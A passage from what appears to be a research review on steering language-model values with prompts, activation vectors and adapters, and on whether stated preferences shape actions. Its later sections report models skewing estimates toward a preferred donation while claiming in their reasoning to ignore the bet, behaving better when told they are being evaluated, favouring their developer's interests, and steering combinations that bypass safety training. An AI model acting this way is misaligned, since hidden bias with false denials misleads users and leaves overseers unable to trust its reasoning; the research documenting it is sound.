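To separate the two kinds of spillover, a developer could start with the approach in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026). It finds how strongly a model can be steered without damaging the text, then measures how fast each of 67 behaviours changes as the strength increases within that range. Measuring these rates for values would show whether neighbouring values rise and opposing ones fall in absolute terms, without the adjustments in *Steering Geometry*. It would be a defect if a vector for security also raised self-direction, and this is a real possibility because Jin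 and colleagues' vectors for those two values pointed in similar directions.

The size of the spillover also matters, and a value prompt gives a useful comparison. Suppose a prompt and a vector both raise security by one point, but conformity rises by 0.3 with the prompt and by 0.9 with the vector. The extra 0.6 is probably a fault in the vector, since the prompt raises security by the same amount without it. The comparison may often favour prompts. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* tested two models and found that no activation steering method beat prompting on the trade-off between the intended effect and side effects, which included changes in language quality, abilities and safety.

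The developer could also rebuild the vector from different examples. If conformity rises with only one set of examples, the cause is probably something in that set, such as the unintended themes that Jin and colleagues found in their first examples for security. Abootorabi and colleagues repeated their analysis of directions with new examples and with paraphrased ones, and CAA's fit to the circle hardly changed. They did not report the same check for spillover in behaviour.

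The most direct test is a dilemma between two neighbouring values. Suppose the woman's parents have lost interest in the festival and would rather she took the course, but she feels she should keep up her great-grandparents' custom. Tradition is now a reason to choose the festival, and conformity is a reason to choose the course. A good tradition vector could raise both values in general and still make the model more likely to recommend the festival here. If it makes the model more likely to recommend the course, the vector is mislabelled.

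## What combining prompts with internal interventions achieves

A developer who can change a model's activations or weights can also prompt it, so the two methods can be combined. Jin and colleagues tested ConVA against opposing prompts to see which had the stronger effect. Poole and Jahanbakhsh used prompts and internal interventions together to steer models toward the same values, and measured how closely the answers matched the values of particular people.

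The researchers started with 959 Americans who had filled in the 57-item Portrait Values Questionnaire. Because many of the profiles were alike, they kept 152 that differed as much as possible, eight for each of the 19 values in Schwartz's refined theory. Language models wrote 1,501 dilemmas, each a conflict between two values from different parts of Schwartz's circle of values, and the researchers reserved 132 for the final test. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered every test dilemma once for each profile, giving 20,064 answers per method.

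Every prompt, including the one for the unsteered model, included an instruction to recommend one side in two to four sentences. This prevents the balanced lists of pros and cons that counted against prompts in the ConVA study.

### Choosing two values for each question

Most questions involve only a few of the 19 values. A language model therefore rates each value's relevance to the question, r, as 0, 0.5 or 1. The system multiplies this by the user's centred score for the value, u:

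s = u × r

The two values with the highest s become the targets.

Suppose the woman with the festival and the course has centred scores of +1.2 for caring about people close to her, +0.9 for tradition, +0.4 for self-direction and −0.7 for achievement. Her question is fully relevant to tradition and self-direction (r = 1) and partly relevant to caring and achievement (r = 0.5). Multiplying each score by its relevance gives 0.9 for tradition, 0.6 for caring, 0.4 for self-direction and −0.35 for achievement, so the targets are tradition and caring. Caring matters most to her in general, but it comes second here because the question is only partly about it.

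The formula always scores an irrelevant value 0, which is higher than the score of a relevant value that the user cares little about. For a user with below-average scores on every value a question involves, the formula as written would pick irrelevant values as targets.

Besides the two targets, the value prompt lists up to two relevant values that should get less weight, in this example only achievement. When Poole and Jahanbakhsh removed this second part, the match with users' profiles fell from 0.363 to 0.295, about the same as for a prompt that described all 19 values. Naming the right two targets was apparently not enough without also naming the values they should outrank.

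### How well the answers matched the profiles

GPT-4o-mini rated how strongly each answer expressed each value, from 1 to 6. The researchers then ranked the relevant values by these ratings and compared the result with the user's own ranking, using Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of values and d is the difference between a value's two ranks (the formula assumes no ties). In the example, the woman's own order is caring, tradition, self-direction, achievement. An answer that swaps the first two scores 0.8, and one that moves self-direction to the top and leaves the rest in order scores 0.4.

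A second judge, GPT-4o, rated from 1 to 5 how well each answer's reasoning supported its recommendation. The table gives both measures for Llama and for a follow-up test on Qwen3-8B.

| Method | Llama, match | Llama, logic | Qwen, match | Qwen, logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.131 | 3.995 | 0.096 | 4.074 |
| Prompt with whole profile | 0.292 | 3.637 | 0.399 | 2.903 |
| Activation steering | 0.336 | 3.46 | 0.343 | 3.239 |
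| Prompt with selected values | 0.372 | 3.811 | 0.541 | 3.488 |
| Adapters | 0.377 | 3.699 | 0.249 | 3.982 |
| Activation steering and prompt | 0.478 | 3.163 | 0.543 | 2.744 |
| Adapters and prompt | 0.522 | 3.41 | 0.593 | 3.301 |

On Llama, the prompt with selected values beat activation steering on both measures. It also matched users' profiles about as well as the fine-tuned adapters, which require training a separate set of weights for each value. Telling the model the user's age, gender, ethnicity and politics instead of their values did not help (0.133).

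Both combinations beat their parts, but the gains overlapped. The prompt alone raised the correlation by 0.241 and activation steering alone raised it by 0.205, while the two together raised it by 0.347, not 0.446. (This doesn't contradict the Bayesian account in which the two effects add up, because there they add on the log-odds scale.)

Adding an internal intervention to the prompt improved the match with users' profiles but lowered the logic score. Activation steering raised the correlation by 0.106 and lowered the logic score by 0.65 points, while adapters raised the correlation by 0.150 and lowered the logic score by 0.40. Adapters were therefore the better addition to a prompt for a developer who has the resources to train them.

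The adapters may have had an unfair advantage, though. They were trained on full-length advice written by GPT-4o, because earlier adapters trained on short answers had produced brief advice that ignored the trade-offs. The steering vectors, however, came from those short answers. The judge that scored the values is from the same model family as GPT-4o, so it may also have detected values more readily when they were expressed in GPT-4o's style.

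The results on Qwen are a bigger problem for activation steering. Adding steering to the prompt left the correlation almost unchanged and cut the logic score from 3.49 to 2.74. Poole and Jahanbakhsh tuned the steering less thoroughly for Qwen, which may explain some of this. They also suggest that Qwen already follows value prompts so well that other methods can improve little on them. If that is right, steering vectors will add less as models get better at following instructions.

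Switching from Llama to Qwen with the same kind of prompt raised the correlation by 0.169, slightly more than adding adapters to Llama did. But a larger model won't necessarily respond better. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite reached a correlation of only 0.354 with selected values in the prompt. The researchers could not steer its activations because Google does not publish its weights.

### What human readers noticed

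The drop in logic scores could come from flaws in the answers or bias in the judge. Poole and Jahanbakhsh think the judge's bias is the more likely cause, and that it marked down self-interested advice despite an instruction not to. Their evidence comes from answers steered only by a prompt, which they argue changes the values in an answer but not the model's ability to reason. Among these, answers favouring personal values such as achievement and pleasure scored 3.68 for logic, compared with 3.86 for answers favouring social values.

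That gap is too small to explain the worst results. With activation steering and a prompt together, answers favouring personal values averaged 2.78. The paper's worked example suggests that the reasoning got worse. Someone who prizes achievement and independence has been offered a funded six-month residency, but elderly neighbours and a sister with newborn twins depend on them. The unsteered model recommends staying at home, while every method based on the person's values leads it to recommend the residency. With activation steering and a prompt together, the answer confuses the options. It warns that "staying with the residency" might mean missing the chance to create something impactful, then advises taking the residency for the sake of that chance.

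Fifty-two people rated a sample of answers for logic and found a smaller drop than the judge did. Their average fell from 4.10 for the unsteered model to 3.88 for adapters with a prompt, while the judge's scores for the same answers fell from 3.97 to 3.41. However, the raters hardly agreed with one another (0.10 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and they did not rate any answers from activation steering, where the judge found the largest drop.

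In a second study, 51 people used a six-point scale to rate how strongly answers emphasised particular values. The value prompt raised ratings of the two target values from 4.44 to 4.62, a gain of 0.19 before rounding. Ratings of other values changed by 0.01 or less, whether or not those values were relevant to the question. By this measure the prompt was precise, but many users might not notice its small effect.

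A change this small could still produce the large rise in rank correlation, because rank correlation depends only on the order of the values. If an answer expresses caring at 4.5 and tradition at 4.4, raising tradition by 0.2 reverses their order. No human readers rated value expression in the combined methods, so it is unclear how much of the further gain they would see.

### Power and achievement

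The match also depended on what the user valued most. With adapters and a prompt, the correlation averaged 0.61 for people whose top value was protecting nature, 0.43 for those who put achievement first and 0.41 for those who put power over others first. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect the model's cautious and prosocial defaults cause this gap. Gemini showed a similar gap between social and personal values.

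Much of the gap existed before any steering. The unsteered model's correlation was 0.24 for people who put nature first, 0.11 for those who put achievement first and −0.04 for those who put power first. The best combination raised the correlation by 0.37 for nature, 0.32 for achievement and 0.45 for power. Power gained the most but still finished last because it started so low. Achievement gained the least, so it is a better example than power of a value that is hard to steer.

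These correlations cover all the values relevant to a question, not just the person's top value, so they don't separately measure how well the model expresses power. But they mean a service built this way would fit some customers better than others. A prompt describing the whole profile hardly helped people who put power first (0.04), whereas selecting two values raised the match to 0.23.

### Personality traits and summaries

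Two other studies found that combinations work best, though neither steered Schwartz values. *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models* tested 14 models with up to 32 billion parameters on the Big Five personality traits. In open-ended answers, steering vectors beat an established personality prompt in 11 models. Combining the two worked better than either alone in 13 models, improving on the prompt by 5.6% to 21.9%.

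The scoring probably favoured the vectors, because the classifier that scored the answers learned from the same statements the researchers used to build the vectors. The researchers rejected steering strengths that made the text ungrammatical, but grammatical text can still be wrong. In one example, a model steered towards sadism described Nemo's devoted father in the film *Finding Nemo* as a villain who enjoys his victims' fear.

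In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026) looked at quality more closely. They had 13 models summarise chats, news articles and scientific papers while steering the summaries' topic, sentiment, toxicity or reading level. These are properties of text rather than values, and readers can check a summary against its source.

Prompts barely affected the quality of the summaries but gave weaker control than vectors in small models. On a sentiment scale from −1 to 1, a prompt for optimism raised the score of a Llama model with 1 billion weights from −0.08 to 0.27. A vector raised it to 0.20 at strength 1 and to 0.79 at strength 2. In larger models, prompts and vectors were about equally effective.

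Combining a prompt with a vector allowed the researchers to use a weaker vector. In Gemma 3 12B, a vector at strength 0.5 with a matching prompt shifted sentiment by about 0.5. Without the prompt, the same shift took a strength of about 1.5. The advantage shrank as the strength increased, and above a strength of 2 the text deteriorated badly with or without a prompt. A prompt with a moderate vector gave the best balance between control and quality.

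Steering also made the models invent facts that suited the target. In 25 summaries by the smallest Llama model, the researchers found 4 contradictions of the source without steering and 9 or 10 with a sentiment vector at strength 1.5. For a model with 8 billion weights, the count rose from 1 to 3 or 4. If value vectors have the same effect, a chatbot steered towards tradition might tell the woman that her school will definitely repeat the course next term. The logic judge in the study of value profiles was told to penalise invented facts, so such errors could explain part of the fall in logic scores.

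The combination also bypassed safety training. Vectors alone produced toxic summaries only at strengths that badly degraded the text, and prompts alone rarely produced them. Together they produced readable toxic summaries at moderate vector strengths. A combination that helps a model express a value it normally plays down could therefore also weaken defaults the developer wants to keep.

### Steering several values at once

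Poole and Jahanbakhsh stopped at two values because using more vectors weakened the effect of each and made the text less stable. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, found the same with writing styles. They tried four ways of combining up to four vectors in two models, and with each method the styles became weaker as they added vectors.

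Even two vectors can interfere with each other. If the unit vectors for tradition and conformity have a similarity of 0.6, as in the earlier example, adding both moves the hidden state by 1.6 along each. If two values conflict and their vectors have a similarity of −0.6, the state moves by only 0.4 along each. The same strength setting therefore moves the state four times as far along the first pair of vectors as along the second.

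Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026), in *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, correct for this by calculating the strengths from the similarities:

α = G⁻¹w

Here w lists the push the developer wants along each vector, G is the table of similarities between the vectors, and α lists the strengths to use. To get a push of 1 along each vector, the developer would use strengths of 0.625 each for tradition and conformity and 2.5 each for the conflicting pair. Strengths as high as 2.5 could damage the text, so the correction may be least practical for values that conflict.

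The correction was tested on climate questions with four values, including social justice and concern for future generations. Judges compared answers from a small Llama model with and without steering. Before the correction, they found that the steered answer put more emphasis on the target value 55.2% of the time and on the other values 49.4% of the time. After the correction, the figures were 56.8% and 42.9%. The correction made steering more selective, mostly by reducing emphasis on the other values, but the rate for the target value stayed close to the 50% expected from chance.

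*VISPA* (Zheng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that selects the six values most relevant to a question from a list of 31. A Llama model then writes a separate answer steered towards each value, which avoids mixing vectors. A second model reads these answers and writes the final one. Because this model needs only the text, it can be a commercial model whose activations the developer can't access.

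On health questions, the steered drafts raised the share of relevant values that ChatGPT's answers covered from 26.7% to 34.9%, while prompts that had ChatGPT play several characters lowered it to 21.1%. With Qwen2.5-7B as the second model, the role-play prompts did better, at 44.3% compared with 36.5% for the steered drafts. This test measures how many of the relevant values an answer covers, but the woman with the festival may want an answer that puts one of them first. Zheng and colleagues also tested this by giving the second model only the draft that best fitted a requested value. On a set of general questions with Llama 2 13B, the final answer reflected that value 37.3% of the time, compared with 37.7% for the role-play prompts.

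## Whether steering what a model says changes what it does

One argument for internal interventions is that changing a model's activations or weights changes its priorities, while a prompt changes only what it says. If so, an internal intervention should also affect what the model does when nobody asks about values. Suppose a woman whose course clashes with a traditional festival gives a chatbot access to her calendar and asks it to plan her autumn. A model that only talks about tradition might praise the festival but still book the course.

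If steering changes a model's answers about values, it has changed what the model expresses. To say that it has also changed the model's values, even in a modest sense, one would want to see the same priority in the model's choices and actions across different tasks. This standard applies to both prompts and internal interventions.

### Controlling utilities instead of outputs

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known case for intervening on values directly. It argues that language models have coherent preferences about the state of the world, and that developers should change those preferences instead of correcting outputs one by one. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although the model may deny this preference when asked outright. Training it to give a better answer to the direct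 question could leave its choices unchanged.

The researchers showed 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as "You receive a kayak" and a 10% fall in global poverty, and asked which they preferred. They put each pair in both orders and sampled repeatedly to estimate how often a model chose each outcome. They then gave every outcome a utility, a number for how much the model prefers it, with an average μ and a variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is

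P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ converts a number into a probability, with 0 giving 50%.

Suppose the average utility is 1.4 for a town reviving its festival, 0.7 for a new bus route and 0 for a kayak, each with a variance of 0.5. The variances of any two options then sum to 1, so the square root in the formula is also 1. The formula predicts that the model will choose the festival over the bus route 76% of the time, the bus route over the kayak 76%, and the festival over the kayak 92%. If the model usually chose the kayak over the festival but kept its other two preferences, its preferences would be circular and no set of average utilities would fit them.

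Circular preferences became rarer as models got larger, appearing in fewer than 1% of sampled triples in the largest. Linear probes could predict the fitted utilities from hidden states, more accurately in larger models. Mazeika and colleagues then asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, and compared the answers with the utilities. The largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

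The researchers also tried to change the utilities of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They had a language model simulate an assembly of citizens with profiles drawn from US census data, collected the assembly's preferences, and fine-tuned Llama to give matching answers. On test questions, its agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%.

This method retrains the model's weights on answers to preference questions. It therefore also trains the model on outputs, although Mazeika and colleagues contrast it with training that modifies "surface behaviors". They suggest activation methods for future work but did not test them.

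Their evidence that the change went deeper is that it carried over to new preference questions and visibly reduced political bias. However, they measured both with the same kind of forced choice they used in training. On open questions, Llama named its highest-utility option 36.6% of the time before the retraining and 30.0% after it. That may be well above chance, but most of the model's free answers did not follow its fitted utilities.

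### How coherent the preferences are

Early critics objected that a model's choice often depends on which option comes first. The authors replied in an appendix that some models show indifference this way. A model that always picks the first option will choose each outcome half the time once the researchers swap the order, so the fitted utilities treat it as indifferent. This is a reasonable answer to the statistical problem, but it doesn't address another common objection, that picking A or B is still a statement about preferences and may not predict what a model does in a task with consequences.

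In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested whether the preferences extend sensibly to new cases. For example, if a model prefers reviving a festival to receiving a kayak, it should also prefer reviving a better-attended festival to receiving the same kayak. They took 100 of the original outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable, then compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives. A set of seven passed if the model never chose a better version less often than a worse one.

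| Model | Sets passed without reasoning | Sets passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped every model. The largest model was less coherent than the mid-sized one, which goes against the claim that coherence grows with scale. The test is strict, since one changed answer can make a set of 20 fail, but it is also lenient in that a model that always chose the same side would pass. The results therefore don't refute the idea that models have preferences, but a utility function that fits one list of outcomes may not predict choices about slightly different ones.

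Studies also disagree about whether models have stable preferences over time. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o discounts future money along a smooth curve much like people's, but they left models with inconsistent curves out of the main analysis. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) concludes that language models lack the stable preferences needed for such a curve. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) argues that deployment context changes a model's measured preferences. A system prompt is part of that context, so prompts may also change fitted utilities.

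### Whether preferred outcomes motivate a model

Even coherent preferences might have no effect outside the questions that reveal them. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this by offering models outcomes the models had said they preferred. They first fitted utilities for seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, using the method from *Utility Engineering*. The utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices, so by this measure the preferences were highly coherent.

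The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical incidents, and translated Chinese texts. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won. In one version the outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. LLM judges compared the two pieces of writing without seeing the promised outcomes.

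Work for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could do better work with different prompts. When the prompt included a direct appeal to try hard, the work won 76.8% of comparisons with work from the same prompt without the appeal. When the prompt called the model "world-class", the work won 61.2% of comparisons with work from a prompt that called it "skilled".

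Harmful causes also affected the work, which won only 40.5% of the time against work with no cause attached, even after the researchers removed refusals. The outcome at stake can therefore influence a model's work, but the ranking fitted from its choices did not predict when. The null result doesn't prove that the models have no preferences, since a professional writer might also do equally good work for two acceptable clients while preferring one. But the result does suggest that changing a model's fitted utilities could leave much of its other behaviour unchanged.

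*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found a related gap between models' stated preferences and their choices in economic games. It estimated preferences from the models' answers to direct questions, then used those estimates to predict choices in the last round, when there were no later rounds to plan for. The predicted and actual outcomes differed most consistently in how much money the models won for themselves.

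### A bet that should not matter

A model's values can also affect answers that have nothing to do with values. In *Value Leakage* (July 2026), Betley, Treutlein and colleagues asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet with a friend, under which they would donate to a good cause if the estimate was above a threshold and to a bad one otherwise. A second version swapped the two causes. Both versions asked for the most accurate estimate.

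The threshold was the model's own median estimate when nobody mentioned a bet. A model that ignored the bet would land on the good side about half the time, averaged over the two versions. The researchers defined

bias = 2(p − 0.5)

where p is the share of estimates on the good side. If p is 90%, the bias is 0.8. One can read this as 80% of answers following the bet and the other 20% splitting evenly around the threshold, which gives 80% + 10% = 90% on the good side.

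Across nine such questions, the bias was about 0.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.6 had the lowest bias of the frontier models, at 0.16. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 had to estimate fewer than 40 million spots for the good donation to be made. During its reasoning, its estimate fell from 54 million to 52.6 million, 48 million, 41 million and finally 36 million. The summary of its reasoning described the 48 million figure as its honest answer "regardless of how the question is framed".

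"Values" is a fairly loose term here. The bias was as high, or nearly as high, when the user and the friend would have to run 200 metres naked if the estimate landed on the wrong side, so the models may partly have been sparing the user embarrassment. The scores also don't rank the models fairly, because the researchers developed most of the tasks on Claude models and a low score could mean that a model has a weaker preference about the outcome.

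### How often the reasoning discloses the bias

A single answer cannot show whether the bet affected it, so Betley and colleagues estimated how many answers must have been biased and compared this with what the models wrote in their reasoning. They gave the models the benefit of the doubt by counting the answers with the most candid reasoning as biased first.

Suppose 90 of 100 estimates are on the good side, which implies that 80 answers are biased. If the reasoning for those 90 includes an admission of influence in 20 cases, a mention of possible influence in 10 and a denial in 60, then at least 50 of the biased answers came with a denial.

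Gemini 3.1 Pro and a Qwen3.6 model often admitted that they were aiming for the good donation. For the Claude models, much of the bias occurred when the model claimed in its reasoning to be ignoring the bet. The researchers mostly had summaries of Claude's reasoning, but they also examined the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8, which almost always claimed to be unbiased and never admitted an influence. Most models' final answers did not mention the bias.

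Disclosure varied in more realistic tasks. In one, a user deciding whether to leave an interesting job for a better-paid one at another company asked for research on how much interesting work matters. Claude models described the research as more favourable to leaving when Anthropic, their developer, had made the offer than when Anthropic was the user's current employer. Most models mentioned a possible bias in fewer than 1% of cases. Claude Fable 5 mentioned a conflict of interest in its reasoning in 57.6% of cases when the offer came from Anthropic, but in 5.1% when the user already worked there.

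A false denial can be unintentional. The model may try to ignore the bet but keep revising its estimates in one direction without detecting the pattern. Either way, a developer can't rely on the model's reasoning to show which values shaped an answer.

### What prompts changed

Betley and colleagues tried three prompts on Claude Opus models to reduce the bias in the bets. The first was Anthropic's published system prompt for its claude.ai chatbot. The second, a system prompt from Anthropic's alignment research, stresses transparency and opposes deception. The third added "Don't give a biased answer." to the user's message.

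| Prompt | Effect on bias | Effect on concealment |
|---|---|---|
| claude.ai system prompt | Fell by more than half in Opus 4.6 and 4.7 | No consistent reduction |
| Transparency system prompt | Fell by more than half in Opus 4.6 and 4.7 | No consistent reduction |
| "Don't give a biased answer." | Fell in Opus 4.5 and 4.6, little change in Opus 4.7 | No consistent reduction |

The system prompts made the models' estimates less biased but did not make their descriptions of their own reasoning more accurate, which is nearly the opposite of prompts changing only words. Telling Claude Opus 4.7 that the question was part of an evaluation had an even larger effect and nearly eliminated its bias at the highest reasoning setting. However, a model that behaves better when told it is being tested may not do so for ordinary users.

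Changing what the model sees can work better than asking it to be fair. In another task, coding agents picked the best of four answers in a file that labelled each answer with a model's name. One model had written all four, and the researchers shuffled the labels, so an unbiased agent would pick each label 25% of the time. On a set of mathematical proofs, Claude Code picked the Claude Opus 3 label 37% of the time and the GPT-4o label 26% of the time.

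On a set of general questions, telling the agents to load only the columns suitable for a fair assessment removed the bias in Claude Code but not in OpenAI's Codex. Telling them to load only the questions and answers removed it in both, because they no longer read the labels.

Something similar happened when models were asked to choose randomly between two leisure activities for a group of friends. GPT-5.5 tended to choose activities that it had rated highly in a separate conversation, with a correlation of 0.82 between its ratings and how often it chose each activity. The correlation fell to 0.53 when the model could use a clock to randomise its choice, and to 0.14 when it could use a simulated coin. It stayed higher with the clock because the model often decided how to interpret the time only after seeing it. Unlike in the writing competition, the model's stated preferences predicted its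 behaviour here, even though the user had asked it to ignore them.

Betley and colleagues' results show a limit of prompts. They don't show that internal interventions do better, because the study did not test activation steering or fine-tuning as remedies.

### Stated values and the advice that follows

*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, May 2026) compared the Schwartz values a model endorses with those in its advice, using 4,941 requests for guidance. For each request, a model first marked whether advice to that user should encourage, discourage or stay neutral on each of the ten values. In separate runs, it wrote the advice either immediately or after four steps of reasoning, and an LLM judge labelled the values in that advice.

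The main score measures how well the stated labels match the labels in the advice, giving equal weight to "encourage", "neutral" and "discourage". A perfect match scores 1, and random labels score about 0.3. These are the results for 500 of the requests:

| Model | Immediate advice | Advice after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.453 | 0.415 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.477 | 0.498 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.477 | 0.432 |
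| Qwen3-8B | 0.442 | 0.399 |

Reasoning made the match worse in three of the four models. GPT-4o often mentioned stimulation, power and achievement in its reasoning but left them out of its advice. Rakshit and colleagues suggest that post-training may favour safe and socially acceptable answers. That would fit the difficulty other researchers had steering models towards power.

Reasoning first reduces the match between a model's advice and its stated values by less than the term "pseudo-deliberation" suggests. In the study's distance measure, moving from "encourage" to "neutral" on a value counts as one step, and moving from "encourage" to "discourage" counts as two. GPT-4o's immediate advice differed from its stated values by a total of about 3.4 steps across all ten values, compared with 3.6 after reasoning.

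Some of the gap also comes from the scoring, which treats a value the advice doesn't mention as neutral. Suppose a model says that advice to the woman should encourage tradition, benevolence and security, then writes a short answer about tradition alone. The two missing values count as mismatches, even though the answer doesn't oppose them.

Rakshit and colleagues also built a system that compares a model's text with a target set of values and rewrites it. Rewriting the finished advice improved the match more than correcting the reasoning did. But the system checks its work with the same kind of judge that produces the final score, which gives it an advantage. This is a greater concern because such judges can be unstable.

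The "actions" in this study are pieces of advice, so the study measures a gap between two kinds of text. It doesn't test whether a model that recommends the festival would also act on that advice, for example by adding the festival to the woman's calendar.

### Actions under prompts and steering vectors

Value prompts can change actions, at least in simulated tasks. In *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (2026), agents used websites on behalf of people with stated values. A prompt about universalism led them to choose organic products, one about frugality to apply discounts, and one about tradition to prefer family-owned businesses. Without a value prompt, they usually chose a default option, such as the first on the screen.

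The agents often stopped at the first item they could justify under the value. GPT-4o finished in an average of 2.6 steps on pages with promotions and 5.86 on pages without them. The prompt changed what the agent bought, but an advertisement could end its search before it found something that fitted the value better.

Prompt wording also affects which actions models choose. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) gave models 15,000 questions, each with four possible actions. When the prompt told them to pick the action that best fitted a named value, they were right 88.7% of the time on average. They did worse when told to answer as a person who strongly holds that value. The study treats this as a gap between knowing and doing, but the largest average drop, Gemini's, was only 3.9%. In practice, it is better to tell a model which value should decide the matter than to give it a character who holds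 that value.

Few studies of activation steering measure anything comparable. *BACH-V* (2026), which comes closer than most, adds a value probe's direction to a model's activations, repeats the same choice many times, and measures how the probability of each option changes. Abootorabi and colleagues also measured choices between answers when they tested for spillover. Both approaches do more than count value words, but picking an option in a described situation is still quite different from carrying out a task.

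*Represented but Not Used* (2026) steers agents while they act in a grid world and a simulated online shop. One trained component reads from the hidden states which action looks best, and another changes those states. The study then compares whole runs with and without steering. However, "value" here means the expected payoff of an action, not a value such as tradition or security. The study therefore shows how researchers could test a value vector's effect on actions, but it doesn't show what that effect would be.

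Researchers often build value vectors from prompted answers, so the vectors partly capture compliance with the prompt. If a vector mainly reproduces the effect of telling a model to sound traditional, it may influence the model's actions no more than the instruction does.

For a fair test, researchers would give the same agent a tradition vector in one run and a tradition prompt in another, at strengths that change its written advice equally. The agent would then plan the woman's autumn from her calendar and emails, without being asked about values. Researchers would check whether it keeps the festival week free and whether its estimate of how likely the school is to repeat the course stays the same. If the vector changed the bookings more than the prompt did, that would be evidence that the vector affects more than what the agent says. If the vector also raised the estimated chance of another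 course, it would be adding the kind of bias that Betley and colleagues found.
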